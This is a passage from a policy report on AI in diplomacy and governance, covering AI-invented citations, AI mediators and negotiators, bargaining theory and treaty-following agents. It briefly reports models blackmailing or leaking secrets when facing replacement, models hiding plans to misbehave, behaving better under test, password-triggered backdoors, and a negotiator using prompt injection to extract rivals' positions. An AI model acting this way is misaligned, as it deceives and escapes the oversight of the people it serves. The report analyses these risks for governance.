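Evidence on officials is more mixed. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, the last of them with 1,345 civil servants. Participants received the same advice from either an algorithm or a human expert, and they did not follow the algorithm more readily. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because a scandal over an algorithm used in childcare benefits had just broken. The advice was also a simple prediction, not a long document. Even officials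 who trust a machine no more than a colleague will miss invented references if they don't check references from either.

### What a human reviewer needs

Governments often respond to concerns about AI by promising that a person will remain in charge. In both countries, many people were in charge, but none of them looked up the sources.

If finding a reference in a catalogue takes five minutes, checking that all 67 in the South African draft exist would take about five and a half hours. Reading enough of each source to see whether it supports the text might take half an hour, or about 34 hours in total. A minister does not have time to do this between meetings, and an official with a day to approve an 86-page document can check only that the references exist.

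The second part requires more knowledge. Almost anyone can discover that a book is not in a library catalogue, but only someone who has read Carney's article or understands welfare law would readily see that it was misused. According to Moonstone, when the South African committee asked whether the government had the capability to lead policy in a field moving as fast as AI, Malatsi replied, "The truth of the matter is we don't".

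Reviewers also benefit from knowing where AI has been used. Malatsi suggested that the officials' silence about ChatGPT turned a drafting mistake into a credibility problem. Disclosure would have helped, but it would not have been enough, since Deloitte's team knew it had used AI on the citations and still missed the errors.

Finally, the reviewer needs the authority to stop publication, and needs it before senior people have committed themselves. A junior official who has to sign off the sources before the document goes to Cabinet can simply ask the author about any that can't be found, whereas questioning a reference after Cabinet has approved the document means asking ministers to admit a mistake.

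### Checks that would have worked

Deloitte could have caught many of its errors at almost no cost. Its team had a complete source list before it used the AI tools, so ordinary document-comparison software could have highlighted every title that was changed or added. This check has to come after the last AI edit, because a model can introduce errors into references that somebody has already verified.

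For documents without a trusted earlier list, software can look up each title in a library catalogue or in Crossref, a public registry of scholarly publications. This takes minutes for a list of 67. It will raise false alarms because many government reports, submissions and court cases are not in these registries. Authors should have to supply a link or a copy for those. A lookup cannot show that a source supports the claim, so for the most important claims, authors could give the page number and the sentence they rely on, as *Unmitigated?* required GPT-5.2 to quote a passage for every risk it reported.

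Even a spot check would probably have exposed the false references in the South African draft. Six of its 67 entries were false, so a random sample of ten would have had a 64% chance of including at least one, and a sample of twenty an 89% chance. Finding one false entry is enough to justify checking the rest. Checking twenty entries at five minutes each takes less than two hours.

Correcting invented references after publication costs far more than checking them beforehand. South Africa's Department of Home Affairs hired one law firm to run the disciplinary process and another to review every policy document it had produced since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, according to iAfrica. The communications department's expert panel is to replace the flawed citations in the AI policy, Polity (2026) reported. This is risky because someone who searches hard enough can find a respectable reference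 for almost any claim. If officials wrote a claim with no real source behind it, the panel should first ask whether the claim is true.

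## AI mediators in negotiations

Officials cannot check a compromise proposed by a language model the way they can check a suspicious reference. But the parties can reject a proposal they dislike, which makes mediation safer than many other uses of AI, provided that they understand what they are accepting and the mediator treats them evenly. The best-known AI mediator is the Habermas Machine, which Google DeepMind built to help members of the public find common ground on political questions.

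### How the Habermas Machine drafts a statement

*AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) describes a system named after the theorist Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people deliberating under ideal conditions will come to agree. The system works like a human "caucus mediator", who talks to each party privately before making a proposal to all of them.

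A typical group had five members. Each spent five minutes writing a private paragraph on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model called Chinchilla read the paragraphs and drafted 16 candidate statements for the group. A second, smaller model used each member's paragraph to predict how that member would rank the candidates. The system then combined the predicted rankings using the Schulze method, a voting rule that prevents near-identical candidates from splitting the vote.

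The system ran this simulated election several times, and the members ranked the winning statements themselves. They then privately criticised the one they ranked highest as a group. Chinchilla used the criticisms to draft new candidates, the second model predicted the rankings again, and the members voted again. Finally, they chose between the original winner and the revised one. The process took about 15 minutes per question.

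The simulated election contributed most to the statements' popularity, according to *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?*, a 2026 follow-up by the same team. A diplomat who only asks a chatbot for a compromise leaves out this election.

### Results with the British public

The study included 5,734 adults in the United Kingdom. To compare the machine with human mediators, the team recruited 75 groups of six and picked one member of each at random to mediate. The mediators were trained and could earn a generous bonus for statements that their group preferred. The other members preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. People tended to like longer statements, and the machine's were longer (126 words on average, against 105), but participants still endorsed the machine's statements more strongly after the team adjusted for length. The human mediators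 were not professionals, so we can't tell from this experiment how the machine would compare with an experienced diplomat.

Criticism improved the statements. Participants in the three main groups chose the revised version over the original 64% to 68% of the time. They might have favoured the revision only because they had worked on it, so the team ran another experiment in which everyone wrote criticisms but the machine used only some of them. Participants still gave higher rankings to the statements that used the criticisms.

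Deliberation also left people less divided. Tessler and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between the shares of a group on each side of a question, so a group split 80% to 20% scores 60 points. The score rose by about eight points on average, but did not change in groups whose members only read and rated one another's opinions. However, opinions also seemed to converge when the human mediator's statement won, so the effect may come from private mediation in general and not from AI.

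The machine's statements reflected minority views. Minorities made up 29% of divided groups on average, and their views had a weight of 29% in the first statements. That weight rose to 36% after the criticisms.

The team also held a virtual citizens' assembly with 200 people chosen to represent the UK population. Opinions shifted in a common direction on five of nine questions. Support for reducing the prison population, for example, rose from 60% to 75%. Views on Brexit did not change. Brexit is probably the closest of the nine to a hard treaty dispute, because most people had taken a side long before the session.

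These results are dated, since the team collected its data in 2023 with a model that was already old. Current models are far more capable, but that alone may not make them better mediators. In the team's comparison, the specially trained Chinchilla did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that had received only written instructions.

### From citizens to states

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) summarises several critiques from 2025. Volpe argues that Habermas saw consensus as a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not its goal, so a machine that maximises endorsement has the wrong objective. Tessler and colleagues had partly anticipated this objection, writing that people may endorse a statement because it fairly records a disagreement, even if it doesn't match their own view.

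Palomo Hernández argues that the target, the training data and the voting rule all contain assumptions about what deliberation is for. These assumptions matter even more in negotiations between states. The Habermas Machine gives each participant an equal vote, and a statement can win even if one participant ranks it last. That may be acceptable in a citizens' assembly, but in treaty talks the dissatisfied participant could be the United States or China, which could walk out. Designers could instead choose the statement whose strongest opponent dislikes it least, a rule tried in an earlier version of the system. But that rule depends on how strongly each party feels, and the 2026 follow-up warns that such rules may reward participants who overstate their preferences.

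Popular statements can also be too vague to use. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) compared ten ways of producing one statement from many opinions. The methods that best represented the participants were not the most useful to policymakers. The comparison covered only ten deliberations and used language models as judges, but the problem is familiar in diplomacy. The loose wording of the Paris Call, for example, probably helped it attract signatures.

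The British volunteers also had little reason to misdescribe their views, whereas negotiators often have a strong one.

### Language models that bargain

For *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) invited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for AI negotiators, then had every negotiator face every other in about 120,000 negotiations. All the negotiators ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so only their instructions differed. In one scenario, they bargained over the price of a chair. The other two scenarios, one between a landlord and a tenant and one between a recruiter and a job candidate, covered several issues, so both sides could gain by trading concessions.

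Friendly negotiators reached more deals, which earned them more points overall in the talks with several issues. When they reached a deal, though, they got less out of it than assertive negotiators did. The overall winner had instructions to prepare thoroughly before talking, by setting its goals and walk-away point and working out what the other side might want. It reached a deal in 81% of its negotiations and ranked near the top for both the total value it created and the share it kept.

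Another entrant took the largest share of the value through prompt injection, hiding commands in its messages that made opposing negotiators reveal their positions. Its opponents rated it among the worst in the competition to deal with, so it did not win the overall prize. A state might readily accept bad ratings in exchange for learning a rival's limits. GPT-4o-mini is now far behind the best models, and newer ones may resist prompt injection better, but a foreign ministry would want to see tests against current attacks before trusting one with confidential information.

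A weakness in one popular model could also affect many negotiations at once. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) argues that when companies let AI agents bargain with their suppliers, systematic errors spread across transactions just as the gains do. The same would apply if dozens of governments used the same model.

### A delegate for each side and a neutral mediator

Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* describes a system that combines bargaining with mediation. Each party has its own AI delegate, which reads the background documents, asks about the party's priorities and plans a strategy. The delegates communicate through a neutral AI mediator and can share information with it in confidence. Each delegate then returns to its party with a proposal and an explanation of why getting more would be difficult. A trusted third party would run the mediator. For higher-stakes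 negotiations, Forethought suggests cryptographic security and code that anyone can inspect.

Forethought concedes that the security needed for high-stakes talks does not exist yet. Protecting what the parties say in confidence is much the same problem as building an AI inspector for confidential data. Another unsolved problem, according to Forethought, is getting an AI delegate to pursue its party's real interests instead of telling the party what it wants to hear.

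*Habermolt* gives some evidence of how well delegates represent people. On this public platform, AI delegates interview their users, keep notes on their views and then join debates without them. Low and colleagues measured how similar the delegates' opinions were within each debate, on a scale where 1 means identical content. Opinions that delegates wrote from their notes averaged 0.745, compared with 0.649 for opinions that followed an interview on the specific topic. In one debate, 36 of 54 delegates opened with the same four words. The comparison is rough because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews, but it suggests that a delegate without specific instructions may fill the gaps with the model's own views. A ministry should therefore brief its delegate on every issue in the talks rather than rely on a general description of its foreign policy.

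People may not want an AI to negotiate for them even when it does so well. In a 2026 experiment by Zhu and colleagues, which Yang and Nyarko (2026) describe in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, more than 200 participants preferred an AI adviser that left them in control, although they got better results when the AI negotiated for them. Governments would probably want control even more, since they have to defend the result at home.

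### Why honest parties lose out

Forethought also admits that a party will sometimes do best by misleading the mediator. Suppose State A will accept at most 8 inspections of its data centres a year, and State B needs at least 4. Neither knows the other's limit. Any number from 4 to 8 would suit both, and if both state their limits truthfully, a mediator that splits the difference picks 6.

Now suppose A falsely claims it can accept at most 5. The mediator picks 4.5 inspections a year (nine every two years), so A gains by lying. But if B also exaggerates and claims to need at least 7, the stated limits no longer overlap. The mediator then finds no deal, although five whole numbers would have been acceptable to both.

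The table shows all four possibilities. Each state's gain is the distance between the agreed number and its true limit.

| | B truthfully says 4 | B claims to need 7 |
|---|---|---|
| **A truthfully says 8** | 6 inspections: A gains 2, B gains 2 | 7.5 inspections: A gains 0.5, B gains 3.5 |
| **A claims a limit of 5** | 4.5 inspections: A gains 3.5, B gains 0.5 | No deal: neither gains |

If A expects B to be honest, A does better by exaggerating, and the same is true of B. Mutual honesty is therefore unstable. A more intelligent mediator would not solve this by calculating better, because both parties would still have reason to exaggerate the numbers they give it.

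### The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem

One might hope to avoid the problem with a cleverer rule than splitting the difference. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no rule can avoid it completely. They considered a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it, and made these assumptions:

- Each side knows what the object is worth to itself but not to the other, and the two values are statistically independent.
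- Each value could lie anywhere within a known range, and the two ranges overlap.
- Both sides are risk-neutral, and an extra dollar is worth the same to them with or without the object.
- Either side can refuse to take part if it expects to lose, and no outsider subsidises the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure can guarantee that strategic parties will trade exactly when the buyer values the object more than the seller does. To keep both sides honest, the procedure has to reward the buyer for not understating its value and the seller for not overstating its own. Together, these rewards add up to more than the value the deal creates.

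The theorem covers every possible bargaining procedure because of the revelation principle. For any strategies the parties settle on in a bargaining game, a mediator could ask for their true values and play those strategies for them, with the same outcome. So if no mediator that gives the parties reason to be honest can secure every worthwhile deal, no other form of bargaining can either.

In the inspection example, A is like a buyer and B is like a seller. A wants the agreement and accepts inspections in return. The comparison is exact only if each extra inspection harms A as much as it benefits B.

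Suppose each state thinks the other's limit is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 12. By Myerson and Satterthwaite's results, rescaled to this range, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when A's limit exceeds B's by at least 3. Splitting the difference can match that procedure, even though both sides exaggerate. Each side's best strategy is to state two-thirds of its true limit plus a fixed amount, which is 1 for A and 3 for B. With true limits of 8 and 4, they state about 6.3 and 5.7, and the mediator still picks 6. But if A's true limit were 6, it would state 5, which is below B's 5.7, and the talks would fail even though 4, 5 or 6 inspections would suit both.

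In this case, the two states miss 44% of the worthwhile deals, but they lose only 16% of the total value because the missed deals are the ones with the least to gain. A third country could make these deals possible with a subsidy, but the subsidy would have to be worth 2 inspections per negotiation, which is as much as the two states together could expect to gain.

### What a mediator can still improve

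A mediator can remove the incentive to lie by making a fixed proposal. If it suggests 6 inspections before hearing from either side, and each side can only say yes or no, neither gains by answering dishonestly. Some possible deals still fail, because a state that will accept at most 5 inspections will refuse 6. *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (McAfee, 2007) showed that a fixed price loses at most half of the possible gains if the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. If the two sides' limits are spread evenly from 0 to 12, a fixed proposal of 6 captures 75% of the value, compared with 84% for the best procedure. That is a fairly small loss in exchange for honest answers, and an AI tool could help choose a sensible number by studying earlier inspection agreements.

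The theorem's assumptions do not always hold, either. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (Garratt and Pycia, 2014) relaxes the assumption about how the parties value money and finds that fully efficient trade is sometimes possible.

Real negotiations also cover more than one issue. If A mainly fears surprise inspections and B mainly wants frequent ones, 7 inspections with two weeks' notice could be better for both than 6 without notice. A mediator that learns both sides' priorities can find this trade.

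Yang and Nyarko tested a way to make people more willing to reveal their priorities. They asked 344 Americans to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In half of the experiment, once a pair had agreed on terms, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 interviewed each side in confidence and proposed a revised deal, which replaced the first only if both accepted. Of 75 pairs, 65 accepted. The price stayed the same in 73 of the proposals, and the model mostly added terms that the pairs had left out, such as payment dates and who would handle the transfer. Participants with the AI mediator rated their satisfaction with the final deal at 5.6 out of 7 on average, compared with 4.9 for those without it.

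This works because of its timing. A buyer with an urgent launch date hides it while the price is open, because the seller could use it to demand more. Once the price is fixed, the buyer can safely mention the date, and the mediator may discover that the seller wants a quick sale too. Older software for improving finished deals had much less success. In a 2016 study that Yang and Nyarko cite, only 21 of 163 pairs with an inefficient deal improved it. That software relied on numerical preferences people had entered before the talks, and they had to reopen the negotiation themselves.

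Some of the extra satisfaction may come from an interviewer's attention, since the comparison group had no interview. The stakes were also low, with a bonus of up to $3, and nobody checked whether the added terms were worth anything in practice. Unlike the buyer and seller of a web domain, who may never meet again, states A and B will probably renegotiate their inspections within a few years. If the proposed terms revealed one side's secret, the other could use it next time.

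### Slant in foreign-policy advice

An AI mediator could also favour one side without anyone intending it. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and the company Scale AI tested language models for bias. For *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), experts wrote 400 scenarios about military escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances. The researchers inserted different countries into these scenarios to produce 66,473 questions, which they put to seven models.

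Alibaba's Qwen2 72B, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and the smaller of two Llama models from Meta recommended escalation significantly more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models' advice also varied with the country's name, and they often recommended less forceful action to China and Russia than to the United States and the United Kingdom. In *Asking AI How to Respond to a Foreign Policy Decision*, CSIS later reported the same pattern for all eight models it had tested by then, with France also among the countries that received more forceful advice.

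Jensen and colleagues stress that their questions have no correct answers, so the benchmark measures tendencies rather than mistakes. Some differences between countries may even be reasonable, because states differ in power and alliances. The study's May 2026 conference version, *Critical Foreign Policy Decision (CFPD) Benchmark* (2026), adds a DeepSeek model but still uses old systems from 2024. Current models may have different slants, so governments should repeat the tests with each new version. In *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, CSIS proposes that the United States and China discuss common benchmarks for how models behave in a crisis.

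The benchmark tested advice to a single state, but its method would also work well for testing a mediator, which makes proposals to two. The parties could run the same imaginary talks twice, swapping only the countries' names. If the mediator offers State A worse terms when it is called Russia than when it is called France, someone should find out why. Brundage suggests that both sides could use their own AI systems to examine a proposed mediator before accepting it, although a state with access only to weaker models could check less.

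Even a slight slant could matter if the mediator rewrites many messages. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) models a network of people whose messages pass through an AI system, and finds that the direction of the system's bias affects where the group's opinion settles. In their citizens' assembly, Tessler and colleagues found no statistically significant link between the slant of the machine's statements and how opinions moved, but the sample was too small to rule out a modest one.

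### When interests conflict

Sceptics can object that talks usually fail because governments want incompatible things, and faster analysis does not change what they want. If one government accepted at most 3 inspections and another needed at least 4, no mediator could find a number that suited both. A government that believes it is winning the AI race may not want any limit.

Brundage answers that private information and the difficulty of finding a solution also cause conflicts. The Myerson–Satterthwaite theorem supports him on the first, since it shows that private information can prevent deals that would benefit both sides. On the second, Thompson and Hrebec's 1996 review of 32 studies, cited by Yang and Nyarko, found that when both parties wanted the same outcome on an issue, they failed to choose it in about one agreement in five, which conflicting interests can't explain. Professional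 diplomats with legal teams presumably make this mistake less often than participants in experiments, but they also negotiate far longer texts.

The reply shows that mediators could help in some talks, but not that they could help in most. A mediator also has to get the parties to be candid. Yang and Nyarko, citing Fey and Ramsay, note that merely adding a mediator gives rational parties no new reason to reveal what they know.

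Conflicting interests are probably the main obstacle to strict limits on frontier models, and an AI mediator is unlikely to change that. It should be more useful to states that already want an agreement but are stuck on details, such as how quickly to report an incident or how much notice an inspector must give. The signatories of the Finnish–Norwegian call would be natural candidates for a trial. They could start with a minor annex and have human mediators work separately on the same text for comparison.

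Sometimes a state's limits can change. State B may insist on four inspections a year only because it has no other way to detect cheating. If it could detect cheating from electricity records, it might accept two, making agreement possible even if State A would tolerate no more than three.

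## Treaty-following agents and automated compliance

Once two states have agreed on a limit, each still has to trust the other to keep it. That will become harder as governments hand more work to AI agents, which use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025), a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, proposes building treaty compliance into the agents. A treaty-following agent would obey its state unless an order, or a step needed to carry it out, would breach a designated treaty.

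The proposal adapts the idea of "law-following AI". O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, describe such systems as agents that refuse illegal orders and also refuse to use illegal means to carry out lawful ones. They think the case for these agents is strongest in government, where immunities and pardons already weaken the threat of punishment. Prison and disgrace don't deter an AI agent either, but one that refused unlawful orders would restore some of the check on leaders that is lost when software replaces officials.

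Without a constraint to follow treaties, an AI agent might breach one because doing so helped its state, even if nobody had told it to. Other governments could not tell whether someone had ordered the breach, and many would assume someone had. Maas and Olasunkanmi also cite experiments in which people cheated more when they could delegate the task to a machine, and in which machines complied with dishonest requests far more often than humans did.

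### What goes into the treaty

The treaty could look much like any other, as long as software can read it. Since agents can process very long documents, negotiators could also write in far more detail than usual. They could set rules for individual data centres, give each party different duties, or include clauses that apply only if a particular technology arrives. Maas and Olasunkanmi concede that many delegations lack the time or staff to negotiate such a text, and that adding clauses creates more opportunities for contradiction.

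The legal obligations would stay with the states, and the agent would have none of its own. For the agent, the treaty would work like the written specifications that AI companies already use to shape their models' behaviour.

The parties would also have to decide which agents to cover. If they covered only those in the defence ministry, a government could send a forbidden order through another ministry. Covering every government agent would prevent this but leave out the agents of private companies, which cannot sign treaties. States could instead promise to pass domestic laws requiring companies to use compliant agents.

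### How an agent would check an order

Maas and Olasunkanmi sketch a procedure for models that reason in writing before they act:

1. The agent looks for possible treaty problems in the goal it has received and in its own plan for reaching it.
2. It finds the relevant provisions and works out what they could plausibly mean.
3. If the text is unclear, it consults other sources, such as rulings by the treaty's tribunal, and ranks the possible readings.
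4. It estimates how likely the action is to be a breach and compares this with a level of legal risk that the parties have agreed to accept.
5. It then goes ahead, or refuses and looks for a lawful alternative.

Running a full analysis for every action would take a lot of computation. Agents could save it for doubtful cases, much as people consult lawyers only occasionally. They could also reuse the reasoning of other agents that had faced the same question.

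A level of risk that seems cautious for a single decision may be too high for an agent, which may make tens of thousands of decisions a year. If just 100 of those were doubtful and each carried a 5% chance of breaching the treaty, the state would commit five breaches a year on average.

### Articles 31 and 32 of the Vienna Convention

For the second and third steps, an agent would need rules of interpretation, usually those in the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. The United States never ratified the convention, but the State Department has said that it reflects customary law, which binds states generally.

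Article 31 requires an interpreter to read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. The context includes the preamble, the annexes and any related agreements the parties made when they concluded the treaty. The interpreter must also consider later agreements between the parties, how they have applied the treaty, and other relevant rules of international law that bind them. If the parties intended a word to have a special meaning, that meaning prevails.

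Article 32 lets the interpreter use supplementary material, such as the negotiating records and the circumstances in which the parties made the treaty, to confirm a reading reached under Article 31. The interpreter can also use this material to determine the meaning when the reading under Article 31 is ambiguous, absurd or unreasonable.

The Convention does not restrict who may interpret a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi therefore see no legal barrier to an agent using these rules to govern its own conduct, although its interpretations would not bind anyone else.

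Finding trustworthy evidence may be harder for an agent than understanding the rules. Negotiating records are often scattered, and those for nearly all Council of Europe agreements are closed. Someone could also plant false evidence of how states have applied a treaty. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite the Pravda network, a group of websites and social media accounts that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence language models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false narratives at least 33% of the time. An agent that consulted only an authenticated archive kept by the parties would be much less exposed to planted evidence.

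### A training run near the limit

Suppose a treaty forbids states to "train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations", where an operation is one arithmetic step. An agent manages a national computing centre. An official orders it to use 8 × 10²⁵ operations to further train a model that has already taken 4 × 10²⁵. The new run is below the limit, but the total of 1.2 × 10²⁶ is 20% above it.

The ordinary meaning of the clause leaves unclear whether the limit applies to each run or to the finished model. The EU's AI Act avoids this ambiguity by counting the "cumulative amount of computation" in its threshold, as O'Keefe and Frazier note in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The treaty in this example lacks the word "cumulative", so the agent considers the treaty's purpose. The preamble expresses concern about very capable models. If each run counted separately, a state could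 build a model of any size over several runs, which would defeat that purpose.

Other evidence might support the opposite reading. The parties might have reported their runs separately for years without objection. The negotiating records might show that delegates deleted "cumulative" from an early draft, either because they thought it unnecessary or because they wanted to allow further training.

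Suppose the agent concludes that there is a 70% chance a tribunal would count the total. Because this exceeds its accepted risk of 5%, it refuses. It then offers to run up to 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which would keep the total within the limit, or to help the official request a ruling.

The official could still get around the agent by lying. If he told it that the original model had taken only 1 × 10²⁵ operations, the same order would appear lawful. He could also divide the work among several agents. Maas and Olasunkanmi warn that each agent might judge its own part legal and attribute the breach to another. To prevent this, the parties could require every model to carry a tamper-evident record of its training.

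An agent might also interpret a treaty in its own government's favour. A foreign ministry's lawyers often choose a defensible reading that suits their state over the one a neutral judge would prefer, and Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that states would deploy agents that never did the same. They suggest that parties might tolerate small differences in interpretation. Here the difference would be large, because one state's agents would stop at 10²⁶ operations and the other's could continue indefinitely.

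The better solution is to define "train" in the treaty, which Article 31 allows, and to let a tribunal decide the remaining cases. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose that such a tribunal could also rule on hypothetical cases, so that agents would have precedents before a real dispute arose.

### Who is responsible for the agent's acts

If the agent starts the run by mistake, the other parties will want to hold its state responsible. The main reference is the articles on state responsibility, which the UN's International Law Commission completed in 2001. They are not binding in themselves, but courts widely accept them as a statement of customary law. Under the articles, a state is responsible for the conduct of its organs and for conduct it directs or controls.

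Maas and Olasunkanmi think these rules can cover AI agents without making them legal persons. The state instructs the agent, supplies its computing power and can switch it off. But the commission's commentary requires an act of state to involve "some action or omission by a human being or group". Maas and Olasunkanmi argue that deploying and instructing the agent is enough human involvement, but other lawyers disagree.

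They reject international legal personhood for agents because it would separate the agent from the state that should answer for it. A new worldwide liability treaty could work but would take too long. The simplest remedy is a clause in each treaty making every party responsible for its agents' acts. The clause would also stop a sophisticated agent from reasoning that it can ignore the treaty's limits because the treaty binds only states and the agent is neither a state nor a state's representative.

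### How well models apply legal texts

Models have improved quickly at legal work. O'Keefe and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored almost 20 percentage points higher than GPT-3.5 on LegalBench, a standard set of legal tasks. GPT-3.5 earned no better than a B in law school exams in 2022, while the later model o3 earned several A+ grades.

The results in international law are good but less reassuring. Maas and Olasunkanmi describe an experiment in which researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the 2025 Jessup competition, a contest for law students. The scores ranged from average to superior, with some near perfect, but the judges found the legal analysis weaker than the organisation. In a simulated war crimes appeal, GPT-4o followed precedent closely, regardless of how sympathetically the defendant was portrayed. Law students did the same, but professional judges did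 not. Treaty partners might prefer the model's approach because it is easier to predict.

Ashley Deeks and Duncan Hollis found a more serious problem, which Maas and Olasunkanmi also report. The models they tested could describe the correct method for identifying customary international law, and their answers looked plausible. But when the researchers asked how the models had reached those answers, they found that the models had searched the general literature and relied on sources such as reports by non-profit organisations, instead of looking for evidence of what states do and accept as law. A model that works this way could easily give wrong answers, even if some of its answers are right.

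All these models are now well behind the best, and current ones would probably do better. But none of the tests measured whether a model will refuse an order that its own government badly wants carried out. Developers often train models on human ratings, which can teach them to agree with their users. An agent with this habit might adopt a strained reading of the treaty, or assume unlikely facts, to justify carrying out the order.

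### Rules that wait until compliance is cheap

Treaty-following agents would obey rules already in force, but automated compliance could also affect when new rules take effect. O'Keefe and Frazier expect AI to take over much of the work of compliance, including running safety tests, writing reports and watching for incidents. A legislature could therefore pass a rule now that takes effect only when AI can do most of this work cheaply, a condition they call an "automatability trigger".

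Their example is an American law against exporting certain AI models without permission. It would cover models that cost more than $10 million to train and that make it much easier for a non-expert to engineer a pathogen. Testing for this currently requires human experts, whom a small company may be unable to afford. The law would therefore take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable automated test existed. The test would have to wrongly flag no more than 1% of the models the law doesn't cover and miss no more than 1% of those it does. It would also have to be available to every company on fair terms, cost at most $10,000 per model, and produce a summary that a person could review. The figures are only illustrative.

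Such a trigger would spare lawmakers from guessing a start date, as the European Union did for the high-risk rules it later postponed. O'Keefe and Frazier add that later changes could be cheaper because companies could update an approved tool instead of rebuilding their procedures. But the trigger would not correct a badly designed rule, so somebody would still have to change the limit of 10²⁶ operations if it became the wrong one.

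Researchers disagree about how far AI will reduce compliance costs. Ohm (2025), in *Toward Compliance Zero*, expects AI to bring them close to zero. O'Keefe and Frazier expect larger costs to remain because software cannot shorten some requirements, such as a compulsory six-month wait before release. Marino and Lane (2026), in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation*, argue that manual methods will be too slow for AI rules, but that researchers have not yet specified how the algorithms for automated compliance should work.

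A trigger could also come too late. O'Keefe and Frazier acknowledge that a dangerous capability might arrive before the tool that makes the rule cheap to follow. They hope the promise of a market will encourage developers to build the tool. But the companies best able to build it may be the ones the rule would regulate, which would give them a reason to delay. Public funding for independent developers, which O'Keefe and Frazier also suggest, would help.

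### Who decides that the condition is met

The sample law leaves the decision to the Secretary of Commerce's "reasonable discretion". To show with 95% confidence that a test misses no more than 1% of dangerous models, evaluators would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous, and it would have to catch every one. There may not be 300 such models, in which case the Secretary would have to judge on weaker evidence or leave the law dormant.

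An international agreement has no single official, such as a Secretary of Commerce, who can decide when the rule starts. If the parties had to decide by consensus, any state that disliked the rule could block it indefinitely. A technical panel that decided by majority vote would avoid this, provided its members did not work for the companies selling the test. The parties could also set a final date on which the rule would start even if the panel had not acted. Companies might then face higher costs than the trigger was meant to allow, but nobody could gain by delaying the decision forever.

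### Can a state prove that its agents will obey?

A promise to use treaty-following agents gives other states little assurance unless the agents refuse forbidden orders and outsiders can confirm that they do. Developers cannot yet guarantee such refusals. Maas and Olasunkanmi cite tests in which leading models resorted to blackmail or leaked secrets when they faced replacement, often despite direct orders not to. In other experiments, developers penalised models for writing down plans to misbehave, and the models learned to hide the plans. A model's written legal reasoning may therefore not show why it acted. Maas and Olasunkanmi wrote in 2025 that existing agents were probably too unreliable for their proposal, which they intended for later systems.

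More capable systems may be better at legal reasoning without being more obedient. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, examine a similar idea, in which states agree on a behaviour specification that tells models not to help violate international agreements. They considered this probably feasible for the models of late 2024, given a few years of substantial research, though that estimate may no longer apply to today's best models. For far more capable systems, they thought it might be extremely difficult and take "1–100? years", because it would amount to solving the general problem of making AI do what people intend.

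A treaty rule is also harder to train into a model than a fixed prohibition such as "do not make biological weapons", because the parties may amend a treaty every few years. The model would have to accept genuine amendments and reject forged ones.

The hardest case is a state that wants its agents to disobey the treaty. It could train a model to ignore the rules when given a secret password, or retrain a compliant model later. Scher and Thiergart point out that most research on preventing such retraining assumes an attacker with less than 1% of the computing power used to build the model. A government might be willing to use more than the original amount.

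To catch this, inspectors could re-run parts of the training, check that the developer had used the agreed specification, and look for obvious hidden exceptions. They would then need proof that the model in use was the one they had examined. Tests of the finished model would help less, since a model may behave better when it recognises a test.

This undermines one of the proposal's main attractions. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but inspectors would need access to some of a state's most closely guarded technology. They would also have to make sure that no other agents were running elsewhere, because a government with a thousand compliant agents could send its forbidden orders to a single unconstrained one.

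The inspectors would not need to see the orders themselves, however, which is an advantage for some agreements. No government would let a rival read every instruction it gave to its cyber forces, but it might let inspectors confirm that its AI agents would refuse to attack a power grid. The proposal is less useful for a limit on training runs. Other states would do better to monitor the chips directly, because an agent could misread the treaty or lie about it.

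A state that intends to keep its promises can benefit from treaty-following agents before other states can verify them. Its agents could check their plans against its treaties and refer doubtful cases to its lawyers, which would reduce the risk of an accidental breach. Scher and Thiergart consider shared specifications worth pursuing before they are robust, because developers could add them to existing training with little effort.

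## Automated tracking of AI incidents from the news

Regulators and treaty partners need a record of what goes wrong with AI systems once they are in use. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy democracies, runs one called the *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, which language models compile from news reports. It held about 19,438 entries in late November 2026 and was still labeled "beta".

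The OECD defines an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm. The total includes both incidents and hazards.

### From article to entry

The OECD describes the process in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. It starts with Event Registry, a news platform that takes in more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same occurrence into "events". About 1,000 events a day involve AI. OpenAI's GPT-4o mini uses a summary of each one to filter out those that seem irrelevant. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.

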